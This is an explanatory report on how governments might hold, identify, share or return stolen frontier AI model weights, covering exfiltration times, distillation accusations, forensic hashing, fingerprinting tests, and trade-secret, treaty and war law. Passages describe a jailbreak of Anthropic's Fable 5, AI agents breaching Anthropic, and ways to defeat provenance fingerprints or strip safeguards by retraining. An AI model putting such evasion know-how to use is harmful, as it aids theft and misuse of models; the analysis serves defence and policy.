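# Custody and Sharing of Seized or Stolen Frontier AI Model Weights among Governments

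## Model weights and how a government could come to hold stolen ones

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as billions of parameters that represent what the model knows. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is among the most capable models of its time, and the company that trained it (the developer) often keeps its weights secret and sells access over the internet.

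Thieves can copy weights, and a government can later recover the copy. The finding state is the one whose police, forces or intelligence service recovered the copy, and the home state is where the developer is based. Both may want to study the model, and the developer will want the copy returned or destroyed. Other governments may ask for a share, or at least to be told. No case has come to light in which governments divided recovered frontier weights. Much of the analysis therefore relies on analogy with captured ships, archives and weapon designs, and the rest on existing law, proposals for AI agreements and technical work on identifying and erasing files.

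Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) makes the usual distinction between open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, and closed-weight models, which stay with their makers. Whoever holds a stolen copy of a closed-weight model can use it much like an open-weight one, without the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's own servers. They can also retrain or compress it, which can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance, according to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA that Help Net Security summarises.

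The developer also can't see how a stolen model is used. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found accounts using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned them. It could do so partly because every request passed through systems it oversees. No one can ban the user of a stolen copy, even if that user is a government that recovered it.

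### Size and copying

A frontier model is a large file, but an ordinary one by data-centre standards. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte and fits on a single consumer hard drive. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer its 8 trillion bits in about two hours and 13 minutes.

Both inputs are assumed round numbers. Engineers also store parameters in two bytes each, or compress them to half a byte each with some loss of quality, and line speeds vary. The times below assume that no other traffic uses the line.

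| Bytes per parameter | File size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4 h 27 min | 27 min |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2 h 13 min | 13 min |
| 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 1 h 7 min | 7 min |

A patient thief can go slower to avoid notice. At 10 megabits a second, the 1-terabyte file takes a little over nine days.

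Model weights differ from other captured goods because they are easy to copy and copying leaves the original in place. A navy can give back a ship it has seized, but a developer whose weights leak still has its model and may not know that anything happened. It has lost exclusivity, which returning a hard drive does not restore. A government that holds one copy also cannot tell from it how many others exist. Allies who capture a single aircraft must settle who gets to take it apart, but they can each have a complete set of weights, so they must instead decide who should be refused one.

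A photographed blueprint is a closer comparison, because it also leaves the original in place. But whoever obtains a blueprint still has to build the machine, which often takes years and requires skills the drawing does not convey, whereas weights are the finished product. The main remaining obstacle is hardware, because a terabyte of weights has to fit in the memory of several high-end AI chips at once to run at a useful speed. A state without such chips can do little with the file except store it, pass it on or trade it.

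### Distillation and stolen access

Much of the public dispute over stolen AI models is about distillation rather than the theft of weights. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. The company's model gains some of the stronger model's capability, but the stronger model's weights never leave its developer. Laboratories routinely and legitimately distill their own models.

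In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese firms of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that from late 2024 onward the firms drew billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from American frontier models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as transfer stations. The executive summary describes extraction by query and alleges no theft of weights.

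China rejects the charge. Its embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations". The public evidence comes largely from American sources. Anthropic gives the most specific figures, attributing more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

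Officials and reporters often describe all of this as theft, which makes the record hard to interpret. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) covered an April 2026 memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, but the passages it quotes from Kratsios are about distillation. Kratsios also wrote in the memorandum that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. Just Security concedes that the gap is difficult to measure from outside.

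Police who raided a company engaged in distillation would find, on the seized disks, stored answers from the American developer's model and a model that the company had trained itself. The developer could complain of fraud and broken terms of service, but it could not claim any of the files as its own. Just Security notes that whether systematically extracted answers count as trade secrets is a novel legal question.

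Criminals also steal the passwords or digital keys that companies use to reach commercial AI services, then use the services themselves or resell access at the victim's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which a thief used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Canceling the key ends this kind of theft, but it does not stop someone who has a copy of the weights, because running them requires no key.

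### Thefts of weights on the public record

There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen frequent distillation attempts, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups usually associated with states. But in September, on the day of the US advisory, Google's threat researchers described model weights as "high-value targets" for espionage and extortion, CNN reported.

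The lack of a publicly known case is weak evidence that no government holds stolen weights. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A government has intelligence reasons to do the same. Two incidents in October 2026 show how close outsiders have come, though in both cases the reassurance about the weights comes from the company concerned. Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber operations to the US government, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had not reached source code or weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The same month, a Saudi citizen was arrested and accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, as 24 Chasa reported in *Стартъп на бивши служители на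 Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, according to Hayes in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, which calls for some caution because it is a second-hand article written with AI assistance.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report that the hackers accessed partly built models in the first break-in. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the material accessed in the second. Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement of 9 November, and Seyfferth (2026),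 in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, report that this material included model weights.

Nothing in these accounts ties the weights to a frontier developer. Fireworks gives its customers access to open models, according to Inc. Russia, so the files may well have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. If this inference is right, the loss would be serious for those customers but of little interest to a foreign ministry. The break-ins still show that weights can leak from a firm that only hosts models.

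### Routes into a government's hands

A government could obtain a stolen copy in at least five ways. No public example has surfaced of a government obtaining frontier weights through military capture or from an ally or a defector. The descriptions below are inferences from how police, armies and intelligence services handle other material.

Police seizure leaves the best records. Fireworks notified law enforcement after its first break-in, and such an inquiry could easily lead officers to a rented server in another country. They would normally take the machine under a warrant, record what they took and answer to a court for it. They would also routinely make an exact image of the disk and examine that, to preserve the original as evidence, so the state that found the weights would hold two copies within a day.

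An intelligence service would probably behave differently. If its officers get inside the thief's network, they have good reason to copy the weights and leave the thief's copy in place, since deleting it would reveal the intrusion. The state and the thief would then both have the weights. The service will also resist telling anyone, including the developer, because any account of the recovery would point to its method.

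Soldiers might take the hardware in a raid or by overrunning a data centre. They would be unlikely to get intact machines with readable records of what data had left before they arrived.

A government could get stolen weights from an ally, but states that share secrets usually insist on originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass the information on without the supplier's consent. The recipient cannot know how many copies the ally kept, and may have to rely on the ally's account of where the file came from.

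Finally, a defector who worked for the developer, or for the organisation that stole the weights from it, may bring a government a copy on a drive. The government has to test the file and the defector's account separately, because a genuine file can come with a false account of who else has it.

### Custody, access and disposal

Three kinds of authority over a recovered copy are easily confused. Custody is the responsibility for holding and guarding the copy. Different bodies can have legal custody and physical possession, as when a court has legal custody of evidence stored in a police laboratory. An access right is permission to inspect, query, run or copy the weights. A disposal right is the power to decide whether to return, keep or destroy the copy. These can be split between governments, so that one has custody without an access right and another can inspect the weights but not decide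 what happens to them.

A right of access to a model can include permission to query, run, inspect or copy it, and these permissions differ a good deal in what they let a state do. A state that can only query the model sends it questions and receives answers while someone else runs it. A state that runs the model controls the machine, and therefore the safeguards and the records of use. Inspecting the model means reading the weights themselves, which generally requires opening the file on a computer. Permission to copy effectively includes the other three, because a state with its own copy has custody of it in practice and can keep it whatever anyone later decides about the first copy.

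Even a state that may only query a recovered model can save the answers and train its own model on them, which is distillation under an official agreement. Limiting the number of queries would slow this down. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges gives a rough idea of how many a determined laboratory might want, though nobody has published a threshold below which distillation stops being worthwhile.

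### An invented case

Suppose that police in the finding state receive a tip from an allied government and seize a server. The server holds a 1-terabyte file that appears to be a frontier model belonging to a developer in another country, the home state. The ally is not the home state and has no known connection to the theft. The server's logs record two earlier outgoing transfers to addresses that the police cannot link to anyone.

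The state that found the weights has physical possession, and its courts may soon have legal custody. Nobody has yet granted a right of access, although a police technician will have had to look at the file to guess what it is. The developer and its home state may know nothing. The ally that provided the tip knows that something was there and may have attached conditions to the tip.

Investigators will look first at the volume of the two transfers. A terabyte each would suggest two complete copies. Smaller transfers would not rule out complete copies, because storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the file to 500 gigabytes, and a thief can send it in pieces by several routes. Until someone identifies the recipients, the police must allow for up to five sets of the weights: the developer's original, the file on the server, the forensic image the police made of it, and one at the end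 of each transfer. That count excludes any copy on the machine the thief used to send the file to the server.

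## Identifying what has been recovered

The police in the invented case have a server, a file that looks like a frontier model and a log showing two transfers. No government has a firm basis for claiming the file until someone establishes what it is and whose it is. This work is urgent because some of the evidence disappears when the server loses power, and the rest can change while the server stays online.

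### Isolation and chain of custody

Officers first disconnect the server from every network, including wireless ones. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide for evidence handlers from the US standards agency NIST, warns that outsiders can use a live connection to change evidence before officers collect it. With stolen weights, officers have another reason to hurry, because a transfer may still be under way.

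Before switching off the server, examiners would usually want to record its working memory, which is lost when the power goes and may hold the key to an encrypted disk or the details of a remote session.

The police keep a chain of custody, a record of who has held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. This record depends on a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from every bit of a file. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Anyone who runs the same file through the same program gets the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

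Guttman and colleagues advise police to hash evidence as close to collection as possible and to keep the hash where the examiner cannot alter it. Otherwise someone could change the file, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. If the governments distrust each other, the state that found the weights could also give the first hash to a court or a third country on the day of the seizure, so that it could later show it had not swapped the file.

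### Comparing hashes

If the recovered file and the developer's file have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. NIST collects hashes of known software for this kind of comparison, with as many versions and updates of each program as it can get. A developer could do the same for its weights, including versions it never released, because a thief may have taken an early one.

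A hash can identify recovered weights only if the file is unchanged. Altering a single bit produces a completely different hash, so someone can slightly change one number out of a trillion and have a model that answers as before but no longer matches the original's hash. This can also happen without any intent to disguise the model, because converting the weights from two bytes per parameter to one rewrites the whole file.

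Block hashes, which are hashes of a file's separate pieces, help identify a copy that has small changes. A 1-terabyte file split into 1-megabyte blocks has a million hashes, which take up about 32 megabytes. If one number in the file is altered, one hash no longer matches, but the other 999,999 still do. Further training or compression usually changes numbers throughout the file, so nearly all the hashes would fail to match. If the copy was compressed, the developer can still try compressing its own weights with common programs. The result may match exactly if the thief used one of those programs with standard settings.

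### Matching altered copies by their weights

Identifying a derivative copy requires testing how closely it resembles the original model. Researchers call this fingerprinting or provenance testing, and they usually try their methods on open-weight models, whose lineage is public.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most direct tests of whether one model descends from another. Each layer of a model contains thousands of interchangeable units, and the random numbers from which training starts determine which unit takes on which role. The test matches each unit in one model to the unit in the other with the most similar weights. The matches are in random order if the models are independent, but if one descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 tends to match unit 2, and so on. The result is a p-value, the probability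 that models with independent starting points would produce matches at least this orderly.

The test compared 21 models of one design, a total of 210 pairs, and flagged all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same data and method, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data, and the test did not falsely identify them as related. The test could therefore clear a company that had independently built a similar model. It also treats a distilled model as independent, so a match is evidence of copied weights rather than distillation.

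Shuffling a model's units defeats this test without changing the model's answers. A second test aligns the units before comparing them, and it still worked after shuffling, across different architectures, and when layers had been retrained from scratch. Its output behaves like a p-value in experiments, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will.

Other methods are less reliable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six of them on 56 models from seven families, counting a similarity score of 0.5 or more as a match. They tested each method on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, except PCS, which they tested on 84 and 588 because it cannot handle one compressed format.

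| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive shuffling | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal states | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal states for chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Patterns of attention between words | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes in internal state from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

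PCS and ICS never matched an unrelated model, but they missed some related ones. On pruned models, which have been cut down to a fraction of their original size, PCS scores fell to nearly zero and ICS scores stayed below 0.58. *SELF* (2025) reports that both also missed some models after large-scale further training.

REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, which compare the numbers inside models as they process a text, have the opposite fault and matched most unrelated pairs. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported similarity above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families, but Tang and colleagues used the method and got an average of 0.75 for unrelated pairs. A cut-off stricter than 0.5 might have cleared more of these pairs, so the 28.6% may understate what the method can do.

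The similarity measure behind all three methods is also a problem. Under sampling conditions typical of this research, it gave 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers. After Tang and colleagues corrected the error, seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same designs with random weights. Training on similar text seems to make models internally similar, so a government that relied on such a test could accuse an innocent company.

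TrFP has a perfect score, but it is Tang and colleagues' own method, so the result needs independent replication. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a fingerprint that needs only the weights and remains stable after compression and pruning. The two papers share an author.

Investigators may also need to know which of a developer's models they have found. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares two models by reducing each table of weights to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and tracking how that number rises and falls from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, this method was better than earlier ones at telling unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series. A second measurement detected differences in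 later training between models with a common base.

### Matching by answers

Investigators who can run the recovered model can also compare its answers with the original's. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this with 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model confidently gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model seldom agrees. In one example, a related model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs.

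When police don't know whose model they have, each additional model they compare it with raises the chance of a false match. At a 1% error rate, comparing the file with 20 unrelated models gives about an 18% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues say the score should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random openings and compares the next token each one predicts. The test declares a match if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with a set of control models. On two collections totaling more than 600 small models, 90–95% of the declared matches were right, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. But with only four controls,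 picked at random, fewer than 10% of the declared matches were right on the more varied collection.

The same test did much worse in the *Stemma* comparison, finding 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-match rate, probably because some models received their questions in a different format from their supposed parent. When every model got plain text, the best rival to *Stemma* reached 81.6%. Police who hold the whole file can choose the format, so this weakness matters less to them than to someone testing a model over the internet.

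It is uncertain how well these results apply to frontier models. Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and the *Stemma* experiments tested up to 14 billion, while the model in the invented case has about a trillion. Most of these experiments also don't include a holder who is trying to hide the model's origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely defeated ten fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A failure to match is therefore weak evidence that a file is not stolen.

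### The developer's reference data

All of these comparisons need something from the developer, which may not want to provide it because it may not trust the finding state and because even a partial answer confirms that a theft took place. The finding state also has a reason not to ask, since requesting reference data from five companies reveals to all of them that it has recovered something.

The simplest solution is to exchange hashes, which reveal nothing about the weights. If the police send their hash first, any company can send the same one back and claim the file, so each side should give its hash to a third party, which discloses both at the same time. A matching hash shows only that the company has the same file, and the thief could pass that test too. A hash that the developer had placed in a dated record before the theft would be better evidence of origin.

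To help identify altered copies, the developer can give the examiner a fingerprint of the model. Tang and colleagues' fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, but the examiner also needs the private test texts it is based on. Chen and colleagues' method would need about 700 numbers for a model with 100 layers. With *Stemma*, the developer can build the fingerprint itself in minutes and supply 40 questions with the expected answers. The examiner asks each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, for a total of 160 queries, which is far too few for useful distillation.

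Test questions lose their value once the other side has seen them. A government that meant to keep the copy could retrain it to answer them differently, and the developer might then fail to recognise it a year later. A cautious developer would prepare several sets of questions and disclose only one.

Comparing the weights directly avoids the need for secret questions, but both models must be in the same place. A trusted examiner, acceptable to the developer and both states, could receive both files and report only whether they match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two tools that would suit this job, though it proposes them for checking compliance with AI treaties. One is a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. The other is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both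 sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. The paper warns that current AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, so the examiner would still need a guarded room with no outside connection.

### Reconstructing where else the file went

A transfer log typically records a time, a destination address and a number of bytes. Even a terabyte sent to each of two addresses would not prove that two complete copies of the weights left. An encrypted transfer looks much the same whatever it contains, and the recipient may not have stored everything that was sent. The address identifies a machine, often a rented one, and someone may have moved the file to another machine within hours.

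Network capacity can sometimes rule out the possibility that a complete copy was sent elsewhere. If the file finished arriving six hours before the seizure and the server's only line carries 100 megabits a second, the server could have sent at most 270 gigabytes over it. That is too little for a complete copy, even with the weights compressed to half a byte per parameter. If the file was there for 20 days on a line carrying 1 gigabit a second, the limit is 216 terabytes, so capacity doesn't rule out a complete copy.

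The lack of a log entry proves little by itself, because a thief who controls the server can delete entries and many systems discard old ones. The police should compare the log with records the thief could not reach, such as the hosting company's traffic and billing data. If the company counted 3 terabytes going out and the log accounts for only 2, the log is missing at least one transfer. An exact image of the disk may also preserve traces of deleted programs or archives. None of these records would reveal a copy that someone made from the thief's own machine before the upload, or one that someone carried away on a portable drive.

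### Working copies and the copy register

The investigation also creates more copies of the weights. Besides the forensic image, the police will hold a backup, which Guttman and colleagues advise keeping at a separate location. Examiners then make a working copy to avoid touching the master image. This is sound practice for a stolen phone, but each copy of the weights is a complete model that someone must later account for.

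The remedy is to open a copy register on the day of the seizure. The register numbers every copy and records its hash, holder, location, purpose and parent copy, and everyone who has had access to it. Guttman and colleagues similarly argue that police must track where shared evidence goes so that an order to remove data can reach everyone who received it. A shortened register for the invented case might look like this.

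| No. | Copy | Holder | Made from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File on the seized server | Police evidence store | Unknown | Sealed |
| 2 | Forensic image | Police laboratory | 1 | Sealed |
| 3 | Backup of the image | Second police site | 2 | Sealed |
| 4 | Working copy | Police laboratory | 2 | In use |
| 5 | Copy for comparison | Trusted examiner | 4 | Erase after test |
| 6 | Developer's reference weights | Trusted examiner | Developer's original | Erase after test |
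| 7 | Possible copy, first transfer | Unknown | 1 | Unconfirmed |
| 8 | Possible copy, second transfer | Unknown | 1 | Unconfirmed |

Five of the eight entries (2 to 6) exist only because of the investigation. The laboratory must also turn off automatic backups for these machines, or it will have an unregistered copy by the next morning.

The police should also extract the logs into a separate evidence file at the start. Guttman and colleagues say evidence managers have no tools for removing part of a disk image, so if the logs were only in the image, keeping them for a court would mean keeping the weights too. Where no law sets a retention period, they advise keeping digital evidence for a fixed time, such as five years, after the case and any appeals have ended. Weights kept in the same file as the logs could therefore stay in police storage for most of a decade.

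## Who has a legal claim to the weights

Once examiners have matched the file to a developer, several parties in the hypothetical case can claim it. The developer will call it stolen property. The state that found the file holds it as evidence, and the developer's home state may request it for its own trial or argue that its export law still applies. The hosting company owns the server. The ally that sent the tip has no property claim.

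### The developer's trade secrets and copyright

The developer's strongest claim is that its weights are a trade secret. US law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights on guarded servers easily fit that definition. The protection survives theft but not wide disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property that a government may have to pay for if it takes them, and noted that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right. A state that found a copy of the weights and shared it without confidentiality terms could also destroy the secrecy that the developer wants to restore.

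No known court ruling from 2025 or 2026 decides whether a frontier model's weights are a trade secret. In the closest criminal case, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. He had taken files on the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, but not a model's weights. The same reasoning would probably apply to weights, which developers guard at least as closely.

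Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years, or 15 if the person intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The Act exempts lawful activity by federal, state and local government bodies in the United States, but not by foreign ones. An official of the finding state who kept a recovered copy for national use could therefore be committing a crime. But the Act applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime took place in the United States, and foreign officials can usually claim immunity for official acts.

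After a conviction, a US court can order the forfeiture of articles that embody the stolen secret and of equipment used in the crime. It then normally orders those articles destroyed, unless a US agency requests otherwise. An agency could therefore ask to keep a recovered model, and the statute gives the developer no veto. If the server is abroad, the court also needs the cooperation of the state that found the model.

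The Act requires courts to keep the secret confidential during the trial. A judge must let the owner object under seal before ordering the disclosure of information the owner claims as a trade secret, and prosecutors can immediately appeal a disclosure order. These rules matter because defendants have a right to test the evidence, which here is a complete working model. A judge could probably satisfy both sides by letting a defence expert examine the file in a secure room.

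Copyright is a weaker basis for a claim because US law requires a human author, and an automated process sets the value of each weight. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Engineers choose the data, the design and the training method, but it is uncertain whether those choices amount to authorship of the weights.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether model weights infringe other people's copyright. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" in copyright law, but held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine songs, since they could reproduce them. Both are first-instance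 decisions, and neither settles who owns weights. If the Munich view prevails, however, songwriters and other authors might object to a government copying a recovered model.

Even a developer with a valid trade secret may not be able to reclaim the weights the way an owner can reclaim a stolen car. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a programmer who had taken Goldman Sachs's trading code, partly because intangible code did not count as stolen "goods". Congress widened the Economic Espionage Act later that year, but trade secret law still mainly gives the owner a right to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing the information. The European Union's trade secrets directive comes closer to a right of return because it lets courts order an infringer to destroy files or hand them to the owner.

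The developer's legal claims are harder to enforce against a government. State immunity blocks most suits in the developer's home courts, and a suit in the finding state depends on that state's judges. The home state can take up the claim as an injury to its national (diplomatic protection), but usually only after the developer has tried the finding state's courts.

### Evidence in the finding state

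The finding state's claim is simpler but more limited. Its criminal law lets police seize the server and hold it for the criminal case until the case ends, but this does not transfer ownership to the state. A warrant to gather evidence of a theft does not obviously permit a government laboratory to run the model for its own research, though national laws differ and a security service may have separate powers. After the trial and any appeals, a court would usually either return seized property to its lawful owner or confiscate it.

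A government can sometimes override its own prosecutors on security grounds, as Switzerland did when it destroyed nuclear weapon designs, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If an intelligence service copied the weights covertly, there may be no court file, and only its own country's law and oversight bodies limit what it does with the copy.

### Requests between governments

If the home state wants to prosecute the thief, it can ask for evidence through mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state gathers evidence for another. Its central authority, usually in the justice ministry, sends the request, and the finding state carries it out under its own law. Treaties commonly restrict the use of the evidence to the case named in the request and let the finding state ask for it back. Prosecutors would do better to ask for the hash, the logs and a statement from the examiner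 than for the full weights, because sending the weights would create another copy.

The main treaty for such requests in computer crime cases is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* calls the most comprehensive and widely accepted binding instrument on the subject. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). China and Russia are not parties.

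Members of the convention must make hacking a crime and give their police the power to copy stored data and remove it from the system where they found it. While preparing a full request, the home state can ask the finding state to preserve the data urgently, for at least 60 days. But the finding state can refuse a request that it considers harmful to its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and a government that wants to keep a frontier model could easily invoke that ground. The convention also has no rules on returning property.

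The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has rules for returning confiscated proceeds of crime. Its definition of property includes intangible assets, so stolen weights would probably qualify. Under Article 52, each state disposes of what it confiscates according to its own law. If it confiscated the property at another state's request, and that state asks for it, it must give "priority consideration" to returning it, as far as its own law allows. The requesting state can then compensate the victims or pass the property to its rightful owner. The confiscating state may still decide not to return the weights, and the convention gives the developer no direct right to them. A state could also return the weights and keep a copy without breaking the rule.

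The UN convention is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, The Record reported. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, listed only three ratifications on 1 September 2026, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three opted out of the provision on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union have signed. The United States is not on the list, and when other countries signed in October 2025 the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty". States can still sign until 31 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*.

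An older treaty, the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, may fill part of the gap. Nearly every state has joined it, including the United States, and its rule on returning confiscated property is almost the same. It applies to serious crimes that an organised group of three or more people commits for financial or other material benefit, so it could cover a gang that stole weights to sell them, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

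### Capture in war

Different rules apply if soldiers capture the copy in an armed conflict between states. By long custom, an enemy state's movable property captured on the battlefield is war booty. It belongs at once to the capturing state, which owes no compensation. In occupied territory, Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations distinguishes state property from private property.

| What the army finds | What it may do |
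|---|---|
| Enemy state's movable property on the battlefield | Keep it as booty |
| Enemy state's movable property in occupied territory | Take it if it could serve military operations |
| Private munitions, or private communications or transport equipment, in occupied territory | Seize it, but return it and settle compensation when peace comes |
| Other private property in occupied territory | Respect it, apart from paid requisitions for the army's needs |

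A server in an enemy military data centre would be booty. The weights on it are a harder case because booty normally covers only the enemy state's property, and the enemy state stole the weights from a private company, perhaps one in a neutral or allied country.

The captor could reply that the enemy was using the weights to fight. Israel's Supreme Court held in the *Al-Nawar* case in 1985 that an army may also take private property as booty if someone actually used it for hostile purposes in a combat zone. Under that ruling, a model used to plan attacks could be booty regardless of who trained it. In occupied territory, the captor might instead call the weights munitions of war, but would then have to return them and settle compensation after the war. No court is known to have applied either rule to an AI model.

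Lawyers also disagree about whether data can count as an object or as property. The first question arose over attacks, because the law of war protects civilian objects from them. If data is not an object, an army that deletes civilian records may not have broken that rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. Israel and Denmark have taken similar positions, while France regards civilian content data as protected. The manual's experts also disagreed about whether data is property under the law of occupation.

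A ruling that data is not property would probably help the captor, because the developer could not then invoke the ban on confiscating private property. The captor could not claim the weights as booty, but it would still own the disk and could read it, as armies have long read captured documents.

### The US order of June 2026

Export controls give the home state a claim that does not depend on ownership or a criminal case. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technology needs a licence before it goes abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export (a "deemed export"). In June 2026 Commerce applied these rules to two of Anthropic's models, the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

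The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. Days after Fable's release, the government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the partner was Amazon.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. As the company described it, the order made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality,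 it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

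The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

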